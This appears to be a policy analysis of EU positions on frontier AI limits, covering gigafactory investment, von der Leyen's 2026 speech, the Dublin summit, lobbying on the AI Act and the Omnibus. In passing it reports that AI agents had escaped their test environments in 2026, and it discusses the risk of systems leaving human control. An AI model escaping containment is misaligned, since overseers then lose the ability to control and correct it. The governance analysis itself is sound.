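Suppose three companies in different countries each plan a training run of 10^27 FLOP. With cooperation alone, their governments might compare test results from earlier models, but all three runs would go ahead. With voluntary pacing, the companies might agree to wait three months, but any of them could change its mind. Under a treaty with a cap of 10^26 FLOP, no government could let its company start the run.

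| When | What the EU or its leaders supported | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | A voluntary G7 code of conduct for AI developers | Cooperation |
| September 2024 | A Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights | Cooperation, through a binding treaty |
| February 2025 | The Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Cooperation |
| 16 September 2026 | Talks with AI companies about slowing down | Voluntary pacing |
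| 16 September 2026 | Work with Canada, the UK and others on testing and verification | Cooperation |
| 24 September 2026 | Global AI standards, with a central role for the UN | Cooperation |
| 13 November 2026 | International cooperation on AI governance, at the Dublin summit | Cooperation |
| November 2026 | A global AI pact, through the G7, G20 and UN | Cooperation, unless the pact turns out to include limits |

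### The record before 2026

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies whose meetings the EU also attends, began the Hiroshima AI Process, and that October it published guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The Commission welcomed both. Under the code, companies should test their models, report the models' limitations and protect them from theft. They should also not develop systems that pose unacceptable risks to safety or human rights, but each company judges for itself what is unacceptable and faces no penalty for ignoring the code.

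The EU's only treaty on AI is a convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU. It requires governments to make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, to assess risks, and to give people a way to complain. These duties apply to public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each government can apply the convention's rules directly or deal with the risks in its own way.

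The convention is a weak tool against frontier risks. It exempts national security and most research on systems that are not yet in use. Governments must consider whether to ban or suspend particular uses of AI, but they do not have to ban any. The Commission signed for the EU on 5 September 2024, but the convention cannot bind the EU until the Council concludes it with Parliament's consent. Even then, little would change for AI companies, because the Commission intends to carry out the convention mainly through the AI Act.

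The Paris statement is weaker still, with shared aims but no enforceable duties. On 11 February 2025, the day von der Leyen announced InvestAI, the EU joined about 60 countries, including China and India, in this declaration on open, safe and sustainable AI. The United States and the UK refused to sign, and the British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and national security.

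None of these agreements could stop a training run, and the EU joined the first two before it announced any gigafactories. So it had no commitment to a binding international cap that the investment could have led it to drop. If the investment had an effect, it would be to keep the EU from taking a stronger position later, when the risks were more obvious.

### Von der Leyen's speech of September 2026

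That moment arguably came on 16 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face hack, when von der Leyen gave her annual State of the Union speech to the European Parliament. According to Soares and Jahangir's *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (2026), she warned that advanced models could make hacking possible "on a level we never thought possible" and that self-improving models were a growing danger. She said that the heads of the most advanced companies were calling for a slowdown on such models, and that politicians should be as clear about this as the people building the technology.

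Ursula von der Leyen called for Europe to "pace the frontier", a phrase from an essay that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published four days earlier. Amodei had asked the industry to slow down, companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, and the US to grant an antitrust exemption so that rivals could coordinate. According to Stanciuc's *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that competition already gives companies a reason to build AI safely.

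The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), an official summary of the speech, lists two international initiatives on AI. The Commission would bring the main frontier companies together to discuss how Europe could support "ongoing industry efforts" to pace the frontier. This pacing would be voluntary, since the companies would decide whether to slow down and by how much. The Commission would also continue to work with like-minded partners on model evaluation, verification and early warning.

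Von der Leyen named Canada and the UK as partners for that work. The UK already has a government institute experienced in evaluating models. Verification means checking whether a company or country has kept a promise. It could one day make a binding limit practical, because governments are unlikely to accept one if they cannot tell whether their rivals obey it.

Some of this checking is fairly easy when the limit is on compute. Suppose a treaty capped training runs at 10^27 FLOP. At the rates used earlier for the gigafactories, a site with 100,000 H100s would need about 290 days to reach the cap, so inspectors who could confirm the number of chips would know that a two-month run there had not broken it. It would be harder to catch a developer that split one run across sites in different countries. Joint work on methods for detecting such split runs would be useful to supporters of a cap,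 even if the governments doing the work had not endorsed one.

The same speech shows that the Commission was willing to propose strict rules for American technology companies. The next day, it adopted its proposal for an EU Kids Act, which would ban social media for children under 13 and make platforms prove that they are safe for minors. Soares and Jahangir expected the proposal to also cover AI chatbots. The Commission's list contains no equivalent for frontier AI, such as a duty to prove that a model is safe before training it further. One reason may be that the EU can protect European children by itself but cannot slow down American laboratories without help from Washington or the companies themselves.

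### From "essential" to optional

Von der Leyen also told Parliament that Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology itself to gain the most from it. She pointed to uses of AI in factories, hospitals, farming and self-driving vehicles. Soares and Jahangir called this a major shift from her 2025 speech, in which she described European AI as "essential" to the continent's future independence.

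The two speeches differ in tone. Von der Leyen's *State of the Union 2025 Address* (2025) opened with "Europe is in a fight" and presented the year ahead as a struggle over whether Europeans could determine their own destiny. She argued that Europe had to build AI, and her main example was the gigafactories. In 2026 she spoke at length about what could go wrong with AI.

If Europe can get most of the benefit by using other people's models, it has less reason to fear a cap on frontier training. The statement also weakens one of the arguments for the gigafactories, which the Council's regulation defines as sites for very large models. But von der Leyen did not draw that conclusion. She listed the gigafactories among the things on which Europe had "already done a lot", and the call for bids stayed open. Building the sites is compatible with her claim about the frontier, because they could still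 be useful for running and adapting models.

The contrast with 2025 also looks less like a steady trend if one goes back to von der Leyen's speech of September 2023. She quoted a warning from AI researchers and company heads that AI might cause human extinction. She called for a global framework for AI and said that the Commission would ask companies to follow the principles of the AI Act voluntarily before it became law. She also offered public compute well before InvestAI, announcing in the same speech that European start-ups could train their models on the EU's supercomputers.

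Von der Leyen's emphasis on risk therefore seems to follow events. In 2023 ChatGPT was less than a year old and prominent scientists had just signed the extinction warning. In 2026 AI agents had escaped from their test environments and several company heads wanted to slow down. The EU's spending on compute grew throughout this period, but she still returned to the subject of risk.

### What the critics wanted

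Risto Uuk heads European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI. He told Soares and Jahangir that von der Leyen had been "unusually direct" about the dangers, but he thought the EU still lacked clear red lines and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. He also wanted a credible answer to what Europe would do if a developer could not show that a system would remain under human control.

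A red line in this sense is a danger that no developer may create. Uuk's last point is the hardest for the Commission. Under the AI Act it could keep such a system off the European market, but von der Leyen proposed nothing in her speech for a system that stayed in an American laboratory. An invitation to talk about pacing is useful only if the companies already want to slow down.

Cori Crider, who runs the Future of Tech Institute, said she was "not thrilled" to hear Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". She also complained that Europe knows it needs its own infrastructure but acts as if it can only advance through the big technology companies.

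There is a good reason to quote the companies, which is that a warning from someone who sells AI is harder to dismiss as ignorance or hostility to technology. Von der Leyen used it that way. But Crider's objection has some force on policy. Companies that propose a slowdown will prefer a version in which they set the pace, and a coordinated pause could also save them money by easing the race to buy chips. A government that borrows their phrase without adding its own conditions has accepted their version as the starting point.

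Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, was more positive about the invitation, which she took as a sign that Europe wanted a role in governing frontier AI. But she warned that expertise at the frontier builds on itself, in talent and the ability to evaluate AI systems as well as in what the models can do. She said Europe needed enough technical knowledge of models and hardware to keep its advantages in applied AI, but did not have to win the race to build ever larger models.

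Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates lobbying, accused von der Leyen of praising guardrails while the Commission worked with the technology industry to deregulate. In her *State of the Union 2026 Address* (2026), she did boast that the EU's 12 omnibus proposals were cutting administrative costs by about €17 billion a year. Vranken's criticism applies better to the rules protecting job applicants and consumers than to those on frontier AI, because the AI Omnibus kept the duties on the most powerful models.

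Members of the European Parliament were divided. In Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), sceptics pointed out that most leading AI developers are based outside Europe.

### The promised meeting with the companies

Von der Leyen gave no date for the meeting and named none of the companies she planned to invite. It is unclear whether the meeting has taken place. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026), which covers the Dublin summit two months later, does not mention it.

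The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic, two obvious invitees to any talks on the pace of AI development, for information about their safety incidents. Those requests carry legal force, unlike an invitation to talks. The Commission would have to be careful not to let friendly talks about a slowdown replace enforcement.

The Commission enforces EU competition law, so unlike most governments it could tell AI companies in advance what kind of safety agreement it would accept. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and specifically mentions agreements that limit "technical development". A promise among rivals to train more slowly could break that rule. The article allows exceptions for agreements that promote technical or economic progress and benefit consumers, provided that the restrictions are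 necessary and do not eliminate competition.

Such guidance would remove an obstacle to pacing in Europe, though companies would need a separate answer from the American authorities. It would allow companies to slow down without requiring them to. The Commission's list of initiatives does not include such guidance.

Major American technology companies signed a voluntary, non-binding code of conduct in September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026). Many scientists have continued to call for internationally coordinated regulation.

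### The Dublin summit

EU leaders held their first summit devoted to AI in Dublin on 13 November. António Costa called the meeting as president of the European Council, which brings together the heads of the 27 governments. He announced three subjects: competitiveness, AI sovereignty and international cooperation on AI governance.

He invited two speakers with very different concerns. Arthur Mensch runs Mistral, which would benefit from more European compute. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a Nobel laureate, has warned for years that AI could escape human control. According to Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks* (2026), EU leaders discussed how to build a European industry and develop the technology responsibly.

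The results Xinhua reported were mostly about money. The leaders called for more investment and closer cooperation to make Europe competitive in AI. Costa wanted faster adoption, less dependence on foreign suppliers, and more public and private funding, much of it through a European Competitiveness Fund in the next long-term budget. Von der Leyen promoted the seven gigafactories, estimated that Europe would need at least €500 billion for its wider technological sovereignty goals, and promised a financing proposal for the leaders' next meeting.

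On safety, Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation. He said the EU would return to the subject in February 2027 and make AI's effects on society a main theme of its Social Summit that year. Xinhua reported no agreement on a cap, a pause or a position for treaty negotiations.

Informal meetings like this one rarely produce detailed commitments, and the leaders also had to deal with Ukraine the same day. The lack of a decision on frontier limits is therefore only modest evidence of reluctance. The imbalance in the agenda is stronger evidence, because the leaders were free to discuss anything about AI, and their specific plans and figures were about investment.

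In a speech in early December, Costa likewise said the EU should be a leading player across the whole "AI value chain", from research to deployment, and should combine innovation with fundamental rights, regulation and international cooperation (The Brussels Times, *EU faces crossroads on enlargement, AI, and economy, Costa warns*, 2026).

### The push for a global pact

The largest obstacle to any international limit is the position of the United States, where most frontier developers are based. In September, President Donald Trump rejected "globalist" control of AI and said the country would keep racing to lead the world in the technology (Datoc, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

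Costa gave the opposite message to the UN General Assembly that week. According to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026), he called for global rules and said that a few large companies could not be left to regulate the AI industry. He wanted the UN to have a "central role" in setting standards, through the Global Digital Compact and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The compact is a non-binding agreement that UN members adopted in 2024, and the dialogue is a discussion forum, so neither could impose limits on developers.

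In the same speech, he presented Partners for Multilateralism, a group the EU had launched with Australia, Barbados, Brazil, Canada, India and Kenya. Neither the United States nor China belongs to it. The EU is building its coalitions mainly with countries that, like the EU, have few or no frontier developers. Such a coalition could agree on standards for the models its members buy, but it could not cap the largest training runs.

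According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, Brussels was renewing its push for a global pact because Trump's party had lost both houses of Congress in the November midterms, partly over voters' worries about AI and data centres. Von der Leyen saw a chance to raise the subject with Congress but did not expect quick results. Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN. She argued that incidents like the Hugging Face hack often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

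Congress can help less than this suggests. Only the president can negotiate treaties for the United States, and Trump's term runs until January 2029. Two-thirds of the Senate must then approve any treaty. A Democratic majority could hold hearings and pass domestic AI laws, but these would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported on 19 November that Trump had again rejected global regulation after the elections, while China's president, Xi Jinping, called for countries to cooperate on safety. A week earlier, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) had reported on a disagreement over a separate US-led alliance. The United States and the EU were both seeking partners, but for different purposes.

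Xi's appeal gives the EU a possible partner with frontier developers of its own, though the partnership would be awkward. In her September speech, von der Leyen complained at length about Chinese trade practices, and her offer of cooperation on AI safety was for "like-minded" countries.

Who chairs the G7 and G20 in 2027 may also influence which route the EU prefers. The United States will chair the G7 and have a strong say over its agenda. Britain will chair the G20, a larger group that includes China, India and the EU. The G20 is therefore the more promising forum for a frontier AI agreement that year, although it works by consensus, so the United States could still block one.

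It is less clear what the EU wants in the pact than where it wants to negotiate it. According to the summary of the Financial Times report, officials warned that fierce competition was leading companies to release powerful models without enough safety testing. That warning would support compulsory testing, or making release depend on the results, but the officials did not call for a cap on training.

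### Canada's board and Britain's compact

Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the 2008 financial crisis. Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, chaired that board from 2011 to 2018. It monitors risks to the financial system and coordinates national regulators, but its recommendations are not legally binding. If the new board worked the same way, supporting it would be a form of cooperation. It could still matter a great deal by giving governments early notice of a dangerous capability and a place to agree on a response.

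In an open letter in November, three safety organisations asked EU leaders to back the board, according to Uuk, which suggests that the leaders had not yet done so. The EU has good political reasons to agree. Carney was in the chamber for von der Leyen's September speech, when she offered Canada the chance to become the EU's first associate member and to form a technology alliance. The board is not in the Commission's list of initiatives from that speech or in Xinhua's account of Dublin.

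Britain announced a newer plan on 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

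Most of that is cooperation, and much of it resembles duties that the AI Act already imposes on companies selling in Europe, so the EU could support it without changing its own law. But the principle of human control could lead to a binding limit in the compact, if governments agreed that a developer must stop when it cannot show that it controls a system. Such a limit would answer the question that Uuk put to the EU in September.

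By early December the EU had had less than a week to consider the plan, so even complete silence would be weak evidence of its views. As a member of the G20, it will have to take a position in 2027.

### Who could commit the EU to a limit

A speech by von der Leyen cannot commit the EU to a treaty. The Commission first has to ask the Council, which represents the member governments, for a mandate to negotiate, and the Council can attach instructions. The Council then decides whether to sign and conclude the treaty, usually after Parliament has consented. In November 2022, the Council gave the Commission a mandate to negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI. A request for a mandate to negotiate limits on frontier training would be much stronger evidence of support than anything von der Leyen or Costa has said.

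Von der Leyen wants to support the industry's own efforts to slow down, while Costa told the UN that a few large companies should not regulate AI. These positions are compatible if a voluntary slowdown is a temporary step towards public rules, but not if it replaces them.

In 2018, Parliament called for negotiations on a binding international treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The treaty would have banned one use of AI without restricting general-purpose models. On frontier AI, two members of Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined the November letter asking for full enforcement and support for Canada's board, but they did not act on Parliament's behalf.

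National governments have said little about whether they would accept a cap, but some have stated their industrial priorities. After Dublin, President Emmanuel Macron of France called for more investment and faster decisions, and said he wanted European AI companies to find compute, capital and customers in Europe. He planned to host a meeting of European technology leaders in Paris on 2 December with Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister. France has signed the gigafactory procurement agreement but the Netherlands has not, so enthusiasm for a European AI industry extends beyond the governments that plan to buy time in a gigafactory.

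## The argument that investment has weakened the EU's will to limit frontier AI

The EU's record since February 2025 fits this argument poorly. Legislators postponed the rules for recruitment software and other high-risk uses but did not change the duties on frontier models, which gigafactory owners would have more reason to oppose. The investment could still have a narrower effect, discouraging the EU from proposing stricter limits than it already has.

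The full argument has four premises:

1. The EU and its member states have a stake in AI computing centres that matters to them.
2. Binding limits on frontier AI would lower the value of that stake.
3. The people and companies who hold the stake influence the rules.
4. The EU's position on limits is therefore weaker than it would have been without the investment.

The last of these does not follow from the others. A government could promote a gigafactory, expect a cap to hurt it, and still vote for the cap because it fears an AI disaster more than an unused gigafactory. So the argument also needs evidence that someone used their influence and that this changed a decision.

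### How much the stake matters

Public authorities have little money at risk so far, so the best argument that they have a significant stake in the gigafactories is political, and it rests partly on their promises to investors. Open Future points out that the tender documents offer operators "significant financial security" and "exceptional revenue predictability". If the Commission then proposed a law that cut the operators' revenue, it might struggle to attract private money to its next project.

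One objection is that the sums are small. The EU has firmly committed €1 billion, which comes to about €200 million a year over five years of payments, or roughly a thousandth of its annual budget. It could write off that much without changing its view of AI safety.

One can reply that governments defend industries in which they own nothing. In March 2023 Germany held up an EU law to end sales of new combustion-engine cars until the Commission agreed to make an exception for synthetic fuels, even though the federal government owned no shares in Volkswagen, BMW or Mercedes. But this reply also weakens the argument about investment, because if a government protects an industry whether or not it has put public money into it, the investment has changed little. France, for example, had a reason to protect Mistral before it had any gigafactory.

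Public investment could matter more where it creates a new interest. Portugal, Estonia and Latvia have no frontier developer, but each could have a gigafactory site. If one of them opposed a cap on frontier training to protect its site, that would be much better evidence for the argument than opposition from France.

### Whether gigafactories will train frontier models

A limit on training would cost a gigafactory little if its customers mostly ran and adapted existing models, but the European Commission's description suggests they would also train new ones. The Commission says Europe lacks the infrastructure to train, adapt and run "the next wave of frontier AI models", and it presents the gigafactories as the answer.

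The sites will probably do little frontier training. In *Built for Purpose*, a policy brief for interface and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, Sieker (2025) counted 36 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by October 2025. American companies had trained 28, Chinese companies six and Mistral two. Sieker concluded that only leading laboratories such as OpenAI, xAI and Google have enough work to be a gigafactory's main customer. Europe has one such laboratory, so its sites would do better to serve many customers with smaller needs.

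Mistral may not need a gigafactory either. Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash* reports that the company announced a $1.2 billion data-centre investment in Sweden in February 2026 and the next month raised hundreds of millions of euros for a site near Paris. Asked who would use the gigafactories, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that they offered "sovereign compute", with data under the full protection of European law. That protection would appeal to hospitals and banks at least as much as to frontier developers.

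Shortly before the call, in slides for a talk in March, Hess (2026) listed the expected split between training and inference as a question that planners had yet to answer. Kyosovska and Renda (2025) ask in the subtitle of *EU Plans for AI (Giga)factories* whether the sites will be "sanctuaries of innovation, or cathedrals in the desert".

Size is a further problem. Sieker cites an estimate that the compute used to train the leading models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. GPT-4 became the first model above 10^25 FLOP in March 2023. If growth continued at that rate until September 2029, when a large gigafactory might reach full size, a frontier training run would need:

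10^25 × 4.4^6.5 ≈ 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP

At the rate used earlier, a site with 100,000 H100s would need more than a century for that. Even if compute grew only 2.2-fold a year, the run would need about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP and take the site 16 months. To finish it in four months, a consortium would need about 400,000 H100 equivalents, four times the minimum. EuroHPC JU sets no upper limit on a site's size, but it pays nothing extra for exceeding the minimum.

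A compute cap set just above the largest models of 2029 would therefore probably not constrain a site of minimum size, but a cap of 10^26 FLOP would.

A defender of the argument could point to the sites' possible American customers. *The AI Gigafactory*, an article in Internet Policy Review, discusses the risk that the EU will subsidise the computing costs of companies it wants to depend on less. If Google rented half a site to run its newest models for European users, a rule that delayed the release of those models could reduce the site's income, wherever Google had trained them. This is a good reply about limits on release, but the AI Act already allows the Commission to keep a model off the market, and the EU has not weakened that power since announcing the gigafactories.

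### The "stop the clock" letter

Legal scholars call the third premise regulatory capture. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), regulation tends over time to reflect the wishes of concentrated industry groups, because they have more resources than the general public and more to gain from influencing the law. The tendency is stronger where technology changes fast and companies know more than regulators, as with frontier AI.

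The most direct evidence that InvestAI's partners put pressure on the AI Act is an open letter of 3 July 2025. Its signatories asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on the law's main duties for both general-purpose models, whose rules were due to start on 2 August, and high-risk systems. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) reported 46 signatories, and the version of the letter on the EU AI Champions Initiative's website has 58.

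They argued that unclear and overlapping rules endangered both "European champions" and the use of AI across industry. They also complained that the Code of Practice for general-purpose models had still not appeared. They did not reject the AI Act itself, and they welcomed the Commission's plan for AI infrastructure.

The letter is closely linked to InvestAI. The EU AI Champions Initiative hosted it, and the initiative's head, Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, signed it. The initiative, led by the American investment firm General Catalyst, pledged €150 billion of InvestAI's €200 billion. When Communications of the ACM asked about the €150 billion, a spokeswoman said that the main investors "stand ready to activate" it and gave no further details.

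Investors who have promised money but not yet spent it can have leverage, because they can still withhold it. The signatories wrote only that a postponement would send investors "a strong signal", and did not threaten to withhold money.

The overlap with individual companies is less consistent. The table compares the signatories with seven initiative members that BusinessDay named in February 2025, and with companies that have joined or considered a gigafactory bid.

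| Group | Signed the letter | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Named members of the EU AI Champions Initiative | Airbus, ASML, Mistral, Philips | Infineon, Siemens, Volkswagen |
| Nordic-Baltic bid | Skeleton | Nokia, Nscale, Telia, Verda |
| German plans | United Internet, the parent company of Ionos | Deutsche Telekom, SAP, Schwarz Group, Siemens |
| French AION bid | None | Capgemini, EDF, Iliad, Orange, Scaleway |
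| Spanish bid | None | ACS, Banco Santander, Multiverse Computing, Telefónica |

Siemens Energy did sign, but it is a separate company from Siemens. Heise online's *Billion-euro project for AI gigafactory of German tech companies failed for now* reported that the five German companies had failed to agree on a joint bid in June 2025, two weeks before the letter. Ionos then submitted its own expression of interest, and according to BeBeez it later planned a bid with the construction company Hochtief. The French names come from TeckNexus' *France’s AION Consortium Bids for EU AI Gigafactory*, which lists five of the consortium's eight members.

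Only two of the 19 companies in the four bidding groups, Skeleton and Ionos, had a link to the letter, and Skeleton's bid became public 16 months after it. Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Telefónica and Telia, which are among the companies most interested in building gigafactories, did not sign. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* reported that no telecoms companies had signed, which is not quite right because United Internet, a signatory, owns the German operator 1&1.

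The comparison may miss some bidders, because the Commission never published the names behind the 76 expressions of interest. Still, many signatories were clearly interested in AI as users, including a supermarket chain, an airline, a sugar producer and the puzzle maker Ravensburger. Such companies worry about paperwork for the software they buy, and a cap on frontier training would hardly affect them.

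### The Commission's refusal

The Commission rejected the request the next day. In the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), Regnier said, "There is no stop the clock. There is no grace period." He explained that Parliament and the Council had adopted the deadlines in law and that the Commission had to enforce them. According to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025), several EU countries had also asked for a pause.

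Regnier offered the companies alternatives to a delay: the Commission could discuss when signatories would start applying the Code of Practice, had set up a help desk, and would propose a simplification law later that year. He then brought up the gigafactories himself, saying that the Commission wanted Europe to be an "AI continent" and that the 76 expressions of interest showed it was moving fast on its promises.

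This is the clearest case of an official mentioning the investment in a decision about the AI Act, and he did so while refusing to loosen the law. He used the gigafactories to argue that the Commission was on industry's side even though it would not grant the pause. Spending may make strict rules easier to defend in this way, or he may just have been ending an awkward answer politely.

The refusal held only for the duties on general-purpose models, which started on time. For high-risk systems, legislators eventually used the Omnibus to grant 12 to 16 of the 24 months of delay the companies had wanted.

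The companies behind InvestAI's largest pledge got much of what they wanted on high-risk systems and almost nothing on frontier models. Timing explains part of the difference, since legislators could hardly have changed the law in the four weeks between the letter and the start of the duties on frontier models. But the Commission could have suspended those duties through the Omnibus, or postponed its own power to fine companies for breaking them, and it did neither.

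### Lobbying on the AI Omnibus

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both investigate corporate lobbying, have published the most detailed account of who influenced the Omnibus proposals. Their *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the Commission's changes to the AI Act and to data protection law with the written demands of technology companies and their associations. The Good Lobby (2026) counts eight changes in the analysis, seven of which closely match what the technology industry wanted. Insurers seem to have had more influence on the eighth, which concerns automated decisions about people.

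The matches on the AI Act are specific:

- DigitalEurope, a trade association that counts the largest American technology companies among its members, asked for the high-risk rules to start at least 12 months after the technical standards appeared. The Commission proposed a postponement.
- DigitalEurope and another association, Dot Europe, wanted companies to be able to decide that a system was not high-risk without registering it. The Commission proposed this too, though the final law kept the registration duty.
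- Google wanted more freedom to use sensitive personal data to detect bias in AI systems and general-purpose models. The Commission proposed to extend the existing permission beyond high-risk systems.

The technology industry's annual spending on EU lobbying grew from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million. Meta's representatives have met members of Parliament's far-right groups 38 times in the current term, compared with once in the previous term. These figures support the premise that companies with an interest in AI rules try hard to influence them.

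Similar wording is weaker evidence that they succeeded, because the late standards gave the Commission its own reason to propose a delay. The comparison also starts from changes the Commission made, so it is less informative about demands the Commission ignored. Meta, for example, asked for a pause in implementing and enforcing the AI Act, which would also have freed it from the frontier duties, but did not get one.

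Even if the account is right, it does not support the investment argument. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl blame American technology companies and the Trump administration, whose interest in weak European rules does not depend on gigafactories. The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, says looser rules could strengthen foreign technology companies in markets they already dominate. That would undermine one of the gigafactories' main purposes, so a Commission that wanted above all to protect its investment in European AI would have had reason to be cautious about the Omnibus.

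An American cloud company may one day sign a contract to become a gigafactory's largest customer. It would keep the lobbying power it already has, and a European government would have a reason to listen. But no company had signed such a contract when the Commission drafted the Omnibus.

### Resistance to frontier rules before InvestAI

France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for frontier developers 15 months before von der Leyen announced InvestAI. Legislators were then negotiating how the AI Act should treat large general-purpose models, known at the time as foundation models. In a joint paper, the three governments supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that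 their proposal would impose no penalties at first.

The governments had companies to protect. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft travelled to Europe after Parliament moved to regulate foundation models in June 2023. That year, 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI were with corporate interests. But the organisation believes two European start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had the decisive influence.

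Mistral's main advocate was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs with good access to President Macron. Social Europe credits him with a key role in turning the French government against rules for foundation models. In June 2023, he, Airbus chairman René Obermann and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, then at a German venture capital firm, launched an open letter against Parliament's draft. Two years later, zu Fürstenberg signed the "stop the clock" letter for the EU AI Champions Initiative, and the chief executives of Mistral and Airbus signed it too.

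The same people and companies therefore wanted weaker rules for frontier models before and after the EU announced its investment. They partly lost the first time, since the AI Act contains binding duties and fines. But Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* says that technology companies weakened important parts of them.

A defender of the investment argument could answer that public money brought new allies to an old campaign against the frontier duties. If so, one would expect the campaign to have achieved more in 2026 than in 2023, but legislators reopened the AI Act and left those duties in place. The defender could still be right, because nobody knows what the Omnibus would have contained without the gigafactories. Supporting the claim would require evidence that a bidder or a host government asked for weaker frontier rules for the sake of a site.

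### Draghi, Washington and the missing standards

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave von der Leyen his report *The future of European competitiveness* in September 2024, five months before InvestAI. He recommended both more public computing capacity for AI and lighter regulation of technology. He cited the AI Act's compute threshold as an example of Europe's excessive caution, noting that some leading models already exceeded it.

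A year later, in September 2025, Draghi called more specifically for a pause of the AI Act's high-risk rules, while saying that the Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines had clarified what developers of general-purpose models had to do. The following week, Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told a parliamentary committee that there would be no "overall moratorium on the AI Act", according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). Two months after that, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules that Draghi had wanted to pause.

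American pressure began just as publicly. Fortune (2025) reported that Vice President JD Vance attacked Europe's "excessive" regulation in Paris immediately before von der Leyen announced InvestAI. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought unfair to American companies. In November, after the Commission had proposed the Omnibus, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in those rules.

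American pressure probably made the Commission more willing to loosen some rules. But like the investment argument, it does not explain well which rules the Commission chose. American companies develop most frontier models, so a Commission that wanted to please Washington could have weakened the rules for those models first.

Late technical standards explain the choice much better. Companies need the standards mainly for the high-risk rules, as Regnier said in July 2025. Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had suggested in an interview that week that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were ready, so she was already considering a delay on those grounds. A journalist at the briefing pointed out that the standards were unlikely to be ready before the summer of 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to start.

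The Code of Practice, which serves a similar purpose for general-purpose models, was also late. But the Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties began, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Developers of frontier models therefore had guidance to follow when their duties took effect, which makers of recruitment tools would not have had.

Late standards cannot explain all of the Omnibus's changes, some of which permanently weakened duties. The broader competitiveness agenda explains both those permanent changes and the gigafactories. Sieker writes that the Commission's main concern shifted in 2025 from regulating AI to competitiveness and industrial capacity. The EU's envoy for industrial AI still linked regulation and investment in November 2026, when he called for a single strategy of simpler rules, faster certification and more investment,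 according to Euronews.

The EU would probably have postponed the high-risk rules even if it had cancelled the gigafactories in March 2025. The standards would still have been late, the US government would still have complained, von der Leyen would still have had Draghi's report, and Mistral and Airbus would still have wanted a pause.

Worry about competitiveness could have led governments both to invest in AI and to loosen its rules, but the investment could still have an effect of its own. If new sites come to depend on the looser rules, governments could find it harder to tighten them again. This effect would probably appear only after the sites have opened and acquired customers, which will not be before 2028.

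### Testing the argument's predictions

If the investment had weakened the EU's will to limit frontier AI, four things should be visible.

| Prediction | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The EU loosens its frontier rules more than its other AI rules | Contradicted | It kept the duties on frontier models and began enforcing them on schedule |
| The loosening begins after February 2025 | Borne out | The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 |
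| States that are bidding for sites press hardest for weak frontier rules | Untested | No government has had to vote on a cap or a halt |
| Officials justify the loosening by pointing to the investment | Contradicted | They pointed to late standards, costs and competitiveness |

The prediction about timing came true but deserves little weight. Draghi's report and Virkkunen's mission letter both date from September 2024, and new laws take time, so the competitiveness agenda would also have led to its first changes in 2025. The AI Liability Directive was withdrawn on the day InvestAI was announced, too early for any gigafactory bidder to have caused the withdrawal.

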